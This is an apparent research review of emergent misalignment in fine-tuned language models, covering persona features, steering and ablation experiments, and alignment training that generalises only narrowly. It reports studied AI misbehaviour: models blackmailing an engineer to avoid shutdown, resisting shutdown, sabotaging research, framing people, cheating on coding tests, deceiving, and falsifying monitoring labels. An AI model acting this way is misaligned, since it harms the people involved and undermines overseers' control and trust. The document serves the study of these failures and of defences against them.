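Two related training files had similar effects. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia, and it then behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model trained only to give such names when asked for a place related to some number. It expressed German nationalism and talked about the imperial and Nazi eras unprompted, though the file contained no nationalist text.

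This is weaker evidence for author inference than the bird names. "Danzig" is still the ordinary German name for Gdańsk, so a German speaker today would fit the file as well. The name also appears often in writing about the outbreak of the Second World War, and word association alone might be enough to bring up the rest.

The other file contained only requests for a dish, each answered with an Israeli one. The model trained on it gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Betley and colleagues examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into more interpretable features. Features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features related to Israeli food had not, so the model had learned something broader than which dishes to name. Word association could explain why the model mentioned Israel more often, but association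 alone less clearly explains why it took Israel's side, since pretraining text about Israel includes plenty of criticism.

### Ninety facts about one man

For the biography experiment, Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that match the life of Adolf Hitler. Each answer, such as a fondness for Wagner, is harmless and true of many other people. They never named him in the data and left out politics. After fine-tuning, the model's answers gave its name as Adolf Hitler, expressed his political views and referred to regaining territory for Germany. Evans says that about 70 facts were also enough, and he guesses that fewer would still work, perhaps with a weaker effect.

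A simple calculation makes that guess plausible. If sixteen independent facts are each true of one person in five, all sixteen are true of only about one person in 150 billion, and fewer people than that have ever lived. Real facts overlap, since an admirer of Wagner is more likely than average to be German, so an actual file needs more than sixteen facts to single out one person.

Three hypotheses compete here:

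- The assistant has acquired 90 unrelated tastes and memories.
- The author is Hitler.
- The author is Hitler on personal questions and the old assistant on politics.

With these facts, unlike the bird names, the broad hypothesis is much shorter than the first one. If each fact is true of one person in five, it takes 2.3 bits to specify, so a list of 90 takes about 209 bits. Picking out one person among 150 billion takes 37 bits. Identifying the author also improves predictions of facts that are not in the file, whereas a list of unrelated tastes doesn't help predict the next one. The model's answer about its name shows that it had done more than memorize the list.

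The third hypothesis, that the author has Hitler's biography but a modern assistant's politics, predicts every personal fact as well as the second does. The file contains no politics, so it can't distinguish the two. But no real person fits the third hypothesis, so almost any prior drawn from human text favors the second. In this case, accurately inferring who the author is leads directly to the harmful answers.

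Harmless facts can still be informative. Evans concedes that a person reading the file might guess that it describes Hitler, because he is so famous. But a filter that checks each example separately would find nothing to remove. The team also obtained a similar effect with US presidents, some of whom appear far less often in pretraining text.

### How widely the effects recur

Betley and colleagues reproduced some of their experiments on open models, so the results are not specific to GPT-4.1. But Evans calls the bird-name result "not a fully reliable effect". It occurs in some language models but not others, and his team does not yet know why.

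In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to collect 6,575 small training files, each of which produced one of eight unexpected behaviors in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One of the behaviors was answering as if in the 19th century. They then fine-tuned five other Qwen and Llama models on every file. Of the 19th-century files, 85 percent significantly raised the behavior in all five models, compared with 72 percent of files overall and 55 percent of those that produced a behavior related to drunk driving.

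These figures suggest that a 19th-century persona is easy to elicit in many models, as one would expect if it came from the kind of text they were all trained on. However, the effects were often modest, and the figures can't be used to estimate how often old-fashioned vocabulary causes such a shift, because every file was selected for its effect in the first model.

Ye and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-5.6 to read each file and pick its effect from a list. The effect carried over to all five other models 84 percent of the time when all three versions picked correctly, and 53 percent of the time when none did. A clue that another model can detect in the text is probably one that models generally learn in pretraining. Effects that other models can't identify from the text may depend more on the particular network.

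People find these effects hard to anticipate. Ye and colleagues had 21 machine-learning researchers read files and predict which of the eight behaviors each would produce. The participants chose a correct behavior in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected from random guessing, since many files produce several behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 86 percent, partly because it often answered that the model would resist being shut down. In the study, 67 percent of the files had that effect.

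### Answers that shift only sometimes

The shift is usually partial. Evans describes emergently misaligned models as mixtures that answer the same question sometimes as the old helpful assistant and sometimes as one of several worse characters. The bird-name model also used its period style only some of the time.

This looks like a posterior average, but an exact average would have further properties. Suppose the posterior gives a 19th-century writer a weight of 0.6 and the modern assistant 0.4, and that each always answers in character. Then, over many separate conversations, 60 percent of the answers to any question about the date, the number of states or recent inventions should be 19th-century answers. If a conversation contains two such questions, both answers should be 19th-century 60 percent of the time and both modern 40 percent of the time. No pair should be mixed, because the first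 answer reveals who is speaking. If the model instead sampled a character independently for each answer, 48 percent of the pairs would be mixed.

The first property, an equal rate on every question, does not hold for emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured the distance between each test prompt and the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over twelve combinations of model and data. A posterior over only two authors, each consistent across topics, cannot produce this pattern. A posterior over many authors, each bad in a different range of subjects, could produce it, but so could a network that treats similar prompts alike.

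Repeated training does not fit an exact average either, since Evans reports that models trained repeatedly on the same data vary in how misaligned they become. Training also does not seem to draw a single author at random, since one trained model can still give both kinds of answer.

### Runs that split at similar loss

Another experiment by Betley and colleagues separates the training loss from generalization much more clearly. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer as a particular US president whenever the prompt contained a code that included his number in the sequence of presidents. They then tested it with codes for presidents absent from the training data. A model could fit the training file by memorizing which code went with which president or by learning to read the number, but only reading the number works for new presidents.

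Models trained with some random seeds reached perfect accuracy on the new presidents, while others stayed near 0.83, the accuracy of guessing on this test. The training curves of the two groups were similar and smooth. In the successful runs, accuracy rose rapidly from the guessing level to perfect during the second pass through the data, with no matching change in the training loss.

This is close to the case of predictors A and B, but in a large language model. No one could have told from the loss alone which runs had found the general rule, or when. Searches of the medical and financial models found no comparable split, perhaps because pretraining had already made the broad solution much easier to reach there. To read a number out of an arbitrary code, the model has to learn a new skill during fine-tuning, and chance can decide whether it learns this in time. However, the losses were similar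 rather than identical, and the failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

Betley and colleagues compare the jump to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has learned its training examples. They know of no earlier case in which a frontier model made such a jump when it had to combine facts scattered across its training data.

A rapid change can be consistent with Bayes' rule. Raising a hypothesis's weight from 10 to 90 percent takes only 4.4 nats of evidence, which can arrive in a small part of a long run. But this change came on the second reading of the same examples, from which an exact Bayesian would learn nothing, so it must be partly due to the way gradient descent works.

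Earlier work also found that generalization can depend on chance. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* trained small networks on data that fit both a counting rule and a rule based on hierarchical structure. LSTMs, an older recurrent design, consistently learned the hierarchical rule, while transformers, the design behind current language models, learned different rules depending on the random seed and training settings.

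Chance also affects whether changes in character recur. Ye and colleagues found that training again on some of their files did not reproduce the side effect, and they note that Betley and colleagues had seen the same. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) examined rare cases in which a trait grew stronger over rounds of fine-tuning. With new random seeds for the later rounds, the growth recurred in 5 of 10 runs for flattery and in none of 10 for another trait. When the researchers also retrained the starting model, the growth did not recur in any of these cases.

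Sudden changes occur during pretraining too. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly as pretraining went on. This is hard to explain if the prior simply reflects how common each kind of author is in the training text, since those proportions should not keep reversing. The researchers conjecture that the representations behind such generalization can suddenly break and recover.

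### Authors, dates and associations

The bird-name result may not mean that the model inferred an author. Obsolete bird names occur mostly in old books, and so do references to a union of 38 states. A model that inferred only the date of the document would therefore answer much like one that inferred a writer. The date explanation fits the telegraph and the 38 states better, since they belong to the same century but not the same decade. Testing for traits that the period does not imply could distinguish the two explanations. Someone who can name 208 birds is probably a naturalist, so an inferred author should also know a good deal about plants and insects, which an inferred date gives no reason to expect.

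Fine-tuning may also change a model's answers by adding a constant bias to its activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject from them. A constant bias toward "19th century" could make answers on every topic old-fashioned without any inference about who was writing. But a bias toward the training subject should also make birds appear in unrelated answers, and a 19th-century writer has no special reason to mention them.

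Author inference failed one test that began with a stated prediction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name favorite sports teams, one on 99 examples from the American South and the other on 98 from coastal states. He expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. He then asked both to rate their support for political positions from 0 to 9.

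The original model put more than 95 percent of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both fine-tuned models spread their answers much more widely, but in similar ways. Their answers favored both gun rights and abortion more than the original's did. When Terry asked the southern model to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, it sometimes gave reasons for the rating and sometimes answered that it had meant 9.

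Terry suggests that the models may mainly have learned to express opinions, since the original model normally denies having any and every training example states one. This explanation doesn't require the models to infer a southern or coastal author. A defender of author inference could answer that a favorite team is weak evidence about politics, or that no real fan has 99 favorite teams. Both objections are reasonable, but anyone could have raised them before the experiment, and if the southern model had turned conservative, people would probably have counted that as a success for the theory.

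*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises a different difficulty. Fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about human characters led the assistant to take on traits of characters it resembled. The persona selection model does not obviously predict this, because the stories contain no direct evidence about the assistant. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model represents human characters and the assistant in overlapping ways, so that training on one changes the other.

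A reader of Betley and colleagues' post proposed an explanation that would also cover this case. Pretrained networks already contain circuits for acting like a 19th-century person or a malicious AI, and gradient descent strengthens whichever circuits make the training answers more likely. It may also build narrower behaviors from scratch, but these would be less noticeable. Under this explanation, how the model generalizes depends on which characters it could produce before fine-tuning, and it does not have to weigh possible authors against each other.

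## Personas found in the model before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens characters that a network can already produce, researchers should be able to find those characters before fine-tuning. They should also be able to alter the result by blocking or strengthening a character without changing the training data. Several groups have tried both.

### Directions and subspaces

As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the list has 5,120 entries, so it defines a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of 5,120 numbers, scaled to length one. If activations consistently lie further along some direction when the text is sarcastic, that direction may be how the network represents sarcasm.

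To project a direction u out of the activations h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

Here h · u is the sum of the products of matching entries. In two dimensions, projecting the direction (1, 0) out of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Several directions span a subspace, and projecting out the subspace removes all of them. Steering instead adds a multiple of a direction. Either operation can show that a direction influences behavior, but researchers need to compare its effect with that of random directions, because almost any disturbance can change what a network does.

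### A reckless writer in an ordinary assistant

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Nadaf searched Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for a persona before fine-tuning it. He had the model answer a question under a neutral instruction, then ran the answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt about a writer who gives reckless and harmful guidance and once after a prompt about a careful and helpful one. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in its activations came from the prompt. He did this for 12 pairs of prompts in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four main directions of difference for each field.

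The subspaces for different fields overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). Random subspaces of the same size would overlap by less than 0.001. The model therefore represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in partly the same way, as one would expect under the persona selection model. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across fields, at 0.80, but about 82 percent of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

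Nadaf then intervened on a version of the persona subspace at three middle layers, with up to four directions per layer. The fine-tuning data were risky financial advice, and the misalignment rates come from questions on other subjects.

| Intervention | Misaligned without it | Misaligned with it | Same operation, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project the subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
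| Project it out of a finished misaligned model's activations | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Project it out of the weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% | Not tested |
| Add its leading direction to the untouched model | 0.0% | Up to 45.4% | 0.0% |

Nadaf stopped the projection before testing the fine-tuned model, so the 0.0 percent reflects what the model had learned, not a filter on its answers. A second pass through the data raised the rate only to 0.02 percent, compared with 25.3 percent without the projection. The rate was also 0.0 percent when the training data was extreme sports advice.

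The effect of adding the direction to the untouched model depended on how much was added. At 15 percent of the typical activation size, 0.3 percent of answers were misaligned. At 20, 25 and 30 percent, the rates were 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent, and at least 98 percent of answers remained coherent. At 50 percent, fewer than 5 percent of answers were coherent.

The random control for the projection matches the number of directions removed but not how much of the activations lies along them, and four random directions out of 5,120 carry very little of the activations. Removing other heavily used directions might also have prevented misalignment, which Nadaf did not test. He did rule out one candidate, a direction that represents the model's usual assistant character. It overlaps with the persona subspace, but removing the overlap first still gave 0.0 percent misalignment.

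Projecting the subspace out of the gradients stopped the trained matrices from changing along its directions, but the model still became misaligned. The existing weights may already be able to move activations along those directions, in which case training would only have to change when the weights do so. Removing the subspace from the activations also prevents the existing weights from having this effect.

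### The cost of removing the subspace

The projection did not produce a narrow solution, because the model avoided broad misalignment but did not keep the behavior in the training data. About 90 percent of its financial answers were reckless after ordinary fine-tuning, and none were after fine-tuning with the projection.

The rate of reckless financial advice is not independent of the main result, because Nadaf scored financial answers on the same alignment scale as the others. Anything that makes all answers more harmless will also lower that rate. Giving reckless advice in one field may also be part of what the subspace represents. Or the model may have learned to give bad advice only while the subspace was missing, and stopped once Nadaf restored it.

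Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, provides better evidence about the choice between solutions. They identified activation directions related to an unwanted concept, projected them out during fine-tuning, and tested the model without the projection. Drake and Eberstadt report that this reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it balanced low misalignment and coding task performance better than stopping training early.

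The training examples and loss function were the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Only the representations available during training had changed, and the model misbehaved much less outside the training domain. This supports the idea that existing representations help determine which solution training reaches. But the method cannot predict the outcome from the original model alone, because finding the directions required a model that had already become misaligned.

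Blocking a direction is also different from pushing the model away from it. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from a misaligned persona while training all its weights on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24 percent to about 50 percent, in three training runs, while steering along random directions did not raise it. Training probably compensated for the steering by moving the model further toward the persona to fit the bad advice, and this extra movement remained when the steering stopped at test time. Drake and Eberstadt also describe earlier work that steered a model toward an unwanted trait during training, which reduced the trait afterward. This resembles inoculation prompting, which also reduces how much training has to change the weights.

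### How the first training step responds to intent

Nadaf found that the first training step raised the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions slightly more when the insecure code came without an educational request than with one. This difference appeared in 69 percent of 75 groups of questions. Adding a sentence that made the bad behavior unsurprising weakened the effect about ten times as much as a scrambled sentence of the same length did.

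But the first training step on ordinary helpful chat favored misaligned answers more strongly than the first step on insecure code. So did a step on insecure code that Nadaf had shuffled so it no longer matched the requests. Intent matters when the content is the same, but most of the initial shift toward misaligned answers has another cause, which Nadaf did not identify.

The effect of this first step on each question predicted fairly well how far the model would shift on that question over 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The measurements for one file predicted the shifts caused by the other file nearly as well, so they mainly reflect how easily the model shifts on each question.

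### Persona features in GPT-4o

Nadaf chose a persona and looked for it in the model, whereas Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started from misaligned models and looked for what had changed. They trained a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text into 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity on a set of test questions before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice, and selected 1,000 features that had become more active. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

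Wang and colleagues interpreted these features by reading the texts that activated them most. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character. Several others activate on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic characters in fan fiction.

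Adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. However, the feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model gave no misaligned answers on the main test but became more deceptive on others.

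The kind of error in the training data also mattered. Obviously wrong advice made features for sarcasm more active, and the resulting models gave more absurd or satirical answers. Subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement instead. We would expect this difference if the model had learned something about the kind of text in which each error usually occurs, whereas a general tendency to give harmful answers would not explain it.

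Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect data. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the examples were incorrect. Misaligned answers appeared only when incorrect examples reached 25 percent of the data for health advice and 75 percent for code. A model's internal state can therefore shift toward a bad character without its answers to test questions showing it.

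Further training could reverse the change. After about 120 examples of secure code, a model misaligned by insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1 percent of the time. Correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps. The caution about response length applies here too. The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good examples from another domain thus suppressed the broad behavior but left more of the narrow skill in place, bringing the model closer to the narrow solution.

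### Where the personas come from

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and could return misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. To prove that a model learned the features from such stories, they would have to remove the stories and repeat pretraining.

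In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo-3-7B forms representations of character traits early in pretraining. They extracted directions for these traits from copies of the model saved during pretraining. Directions from the first 0.22 percent of pretraining could already steer the finished assistant, though they kept changing afterward.

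Drake and Eberstadt also found a misaligned persona in the pretrained version of Qwen2.5. Using its activations, they could rank a misaligned response above an aligned one about 89 percent of the time. When they added a persona direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining, the second model gave misaligned answers 2.8 percent of the time, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. They note that recent pretraining data may include text written by aligned assistants, so a persona present after pretraining need not come entirely from human writing. The origin of Nadaf's subspace is less certain, because he extracted it from a model that had already been trained as an assistant.

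### Cheap representations and inferred authors

These experiments show that a simple internal change can shift a network's conduct broadly. A network that already has a direction for bad conduct in many fields can fit examples of bad advice by moving along that direction, which is how Wang and colleagues explain their results.

A network can start giving harmful advice on many topics after training on bad medical advice without inferring an author. It could have one internal quantity, s, that makes all its advice more harmful as it rises. Training on bad medical advice would raise s because this lowers the loss. Holding s at zero during training would prevent the broad change, and increasing s in the network before fine-tuning would produce it. This network would reproduce Nadaf's main results without containing hypotheses about writers or odds between them.

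Nadaf's prompts described a person mainly by the guidance that person gives, so the resulting directions could represent harmful guidance rather than a character. Evidence for a character would have to come from traits that harmful guidance does not imply. Wang's sarcasm features provide some evidence of this kind, although sarcasm may be a property of the text as much as of its author.

Showing that the model computes a posterior would require even stronger evidence. Neither Nadaf nor Wang measured prior weights for possible authors before fine-tuning and used them to calculate how far the model would change. The success of direct steering is not evidence of this either, because steering bypasses the step in which training data would change the weights.

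Nadaf favors author inference. Besides the response to intent, he points out that the subspace exists before fine-tuning and that models trained separately on medical, financial and sports advice moved in nearly the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes. This is good evidence that training reuses existing structure, but any representation of bad advice that training can easily use would produce the same agreement.

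Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found a similar overlap in attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the same three kinds of advice and ranked each model's heads by how strongly they moved activations toward misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five in every model. Restoring the original outputs of each model's top five heads reduced misalignment from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial model, from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports model, and from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical model. Restoring random sets of heads had much less effect. The test used only nine questions, and shared heads, like shared directions, could produce either a character or a simpler tendency.

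### Similarity to the training data

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, from November 2026, still describes the cause of such broad generalization as contested. One alternative to the persona explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model most on prompts it already represents as similar to the training prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Mingxuan Li and colleagues base this account on the finding, described earlier, that a fine-tuned model's answers tend to be less harmful when the questions are further from the training data. Before fine-tuning, harmfulness and distance were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

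They then changed the format of the training data while keeping the content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as Python functions that returned the same advice. On average, models trained on the code versions gave about half as many misaligned answers to ordinary questions as models trained on the advice versions. The similarity account predicts this because the test questions look more like requests for advice than requests for code. Author inference can explain it only if bad advice inside a Python function is weaker evidence of a bad author.

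Li and colleagues also dispute that all misaligned models share one direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial training had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical and insecure-code training had a similarity of −0.04. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Projecting the medical model's own direction out of its activations reduced its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but projecting out the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 percent. The agreement Nadaf found may therefore depend on his three models having learned from advice in the same format.

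Their main argument against personas is based on comparing fine-tuned models with models that were told to be evil or given eight examples of evil answers. If fine-tuning simply installs an evil character, harmfulness should depend on distance from the insecure-code data in the same way in all three cases. The table gives the correlation between harmfulness and this distance.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
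|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The contrast is clear on average, but Olmo shows the same correlation when given an evil instruction as it does after fine-tuning. The instructed Olmo had never trained on the insecure code, so similarity to that code cannot explain the correlation. Some questions may invite harmful answers more than others. Li and colleagues partly checked for this and found that open-ended questions tended to be closer to the medical, financial and sports data, though not to the insecure code. Their correlations also use averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which hides much of the variation between individual questions.

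The comparison rules out a uniformly evil character, but it is consistent with a posterior over many authors who misbehave in different ranges of subjects. An instruction to be evil applies to every subject, whereas a file of flawed code is stronger evidence of how its author behaves when programming than when cooking.

Another experiment is hard for both accounts to explain. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, which should not change which persona the model answers as. Yet the average harmfulness of the answers varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 between versions of the same question. Distance from the training data did not predict these changes either. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harmfulness on other questions predicted them better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but fitting it requires harmfulness scores from a model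 that is already misaligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein found independent support for similarity. After training on insecure code, truthfulness declined in 13 combinations of model and random seed, while general alignment declined in 7. Giving someone flawed code without a warning is closer to deception than to violence or power-seeking, so one would expect truthfulness to decline first. Training on reckless medical advice, which is closer in subject to their questions about safety and harm, reduced general alignment in all 12 models. Stopping training early did not prevent this in any model while keeping 90 percent of the trained behavior.

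### Loss of earlier alignment

Fine-tuning might also erode the model's alignment training and expose the pretrained network's behavior. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code does this. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were initially better aligned lost more of their alignment (a correlation of −0.60), as expected under this account, but they warn that those models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

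Drake and Eberstadt tested the idea by measuring movement along two nearly perpendicular directions, one leading back toward the pretrained network and the other toward a misaligned persona. Training on insecure code and training on secure code moved the assistant model back toward the pretrained network by almost the same amount, whether they trained small adapters or all the weights. Only adapter training on insecure code, the one combination that caused noticeable misalignment, moved it toward the persona. That difference partly follows from the method, because they had estimated the persona direction from the misaligned adapter models. However, models that still behaved well had moved about as far back toward the pretrained network as the misaligned ones, which is strong evidence against erosion of alignment as the main cause.

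Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only about 0.3 between the harmlessness scores of the fine-tuned and pretrained models. The correlation should be higher if fine-tuning merely uncovered the pretrained network, because the two models would then misbehave on the same questions. Base models also become misaligned when fine-tuned, even though they have no alignment training to lose.

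General damage to the model may explain some weaker effects. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers, misaligned and incoherent answers increased together, and misalignment stayed below 1 percent in models that remained coherent. Such damage does not explain the main result, since models trained on bad advice can be both coherent and misaligned.

### Training a model to say what it disbelieves

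Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, propose that misalignment comes from a conflict between what a model outputs and what it still represents as true. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless but wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent at the mildest level to more than 60 percent at the most extreme. In every subject, the less the original model represented the answers as true, the more misaligned it became after fine-tuning.

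They then taught the model single false statements about recent events in two ways. In one set of files, a model had been told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other set described a world in which the statement was true, along with its consequences. The second set produced less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. Models that still represented the true fact most strongly after training tended to be the most misaligned.

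Persona directions could not predict this difference. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the training files on eight of them, including dishonesty and manipulativeness, and the two kinds of false file scored about the same. The scores could identify false data but not which kind would do more harm. This counts against using persona directions to screen training data, even though steering with similar directions can control behavior.

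Inference about the author could still explain the misalignment. A writer who knowingly states a falsehood is more likely to misbehave elsewhere than one who believes it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model on false statements that it strongly disbelieves but that clearly come from honest, misinformed people. Misalignment should be just as large if internal conflict causes it, but much smaller if inference about the author does.

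## Alignment training that stays narrow

In most of the fine-tuning experiments so far, narrow training changes a model's behavior broadly. But training meant to improve a model's conduct often makes it behave well only in situations like those in the training data and leaves its behavior elsewhere much as before. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Other researchers at Anthropic had published a detailed case supporting this judgment in May 2026.

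### A test built from fictional dilemmas

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault that Anthropic had reported the year before, in which AI models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The main test averages results across three kinds of dilemma, in which a model with a strong goal can pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 percent of the time. Most of the experiments used Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so their pretraining data could not have included them.

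Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes of the misconduct: training for good behavior accidentally rewarded it, training for skills generalized badly, or safety training had gaps. They think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the test has the model act on its own with software tools. They argue that the model relied in this unfamiliar setting on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name.

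This is the same coverage problem, but with good data instead of bad. The chat examples determined how the model behaved in chat, but its behavior as an agent depended largely on the prior.

### Training on cases like the test

The team first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar in structure to the test, had the model answer them, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined the unethical option. Fine-tuning on these lowered the misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 percent. For another version, they gave the model instructions while it wrote its answers, for instance to be transparent and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. These answers discussed ethics at more length, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

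In a third kind of data, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight and asks the assistant for advice. The assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added (Claude Sonnet 4) | – | 22% |
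| Dilemmas like the test, ordinary answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, answers written under ethical instructions | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, enlarged | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues describe the last result as zero in their introduction, but their later comparisons imply about 1 percent. Either way, the advice data did as well as a dataset 28 times its size that resembled the test.

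The models differed more on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on the dilemmas did not reduce misalignment there, even though it had nearly eliminated misconduct on the test. The model trained on advice had the best overall score.

Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmails anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on the dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence of the data's effect.

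### Equal scores and different solutions

A model trained on the dilemmas can reach 1 percent in at least two ways. It may have become more scrupulous in general, or it may have learned to decline a tempting shortcut only when the shortcut is combined with a strong goal. Both solutions give equally good training loss and test scores, so neither measure shows which one the model learned. The audit includes other situations, and its results point toward the narrow solution.

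In the advice data, the AI never has to choose an action for itself. A model that learned only to advise users well would fit those data perfectly but take the unethical option in 22 percent of test runs. A much lower rate of misconduct is therefore strong evidence against that narrow solution. Suppose the narrow and broad solutions are equally likely beforehand, and the broad one misbehaves 1 percent of the time. Twenty independent test runs without misconduct would then favor the broad solution by (0.99/0.78)^20, or about 118 to 1. For a model trained on the dilemmas themselves, the same twenty runs would be no evidence against the narrow solution, because that solution would also avoid misconduct on the test.

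Even so, the advice data and the test both present a recognizable ethical problem. A model could handle every such problem well and still cut corners in routine work where nobody has raised an ethical question. The audit makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. Blackmail tests would have missed most of the behavior in four case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026, in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified the labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers.

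Nobody can test a model in every environment, so every alignment score is a proxy, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges. A model may also detect that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about the evaluation respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what one might fear. Models that scored better on the test tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models.

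### What the better answers added

The first set of dilemmas probably helped so little because the transcripts came from the model itself, even though every one shows an assistant behaving well. If Sonnet 4 also took the unethical option in 22 percent of the training dilemmas, it already gave each recorded answer 78 percent of the probability that an assistant who always declines would give it. The difference in log probability is −log 0.78, or 0.248 nats per transcript. Over 10,000 transcripts, this adds up to about 2,480 nats, which would leave an exact Bayesian in no doubt that the assistant always declines. But gradient descent follows the average per token, and a transcript averages 3,000 tokens including the prompt, so the difference is only about 0.0001 nats per token.

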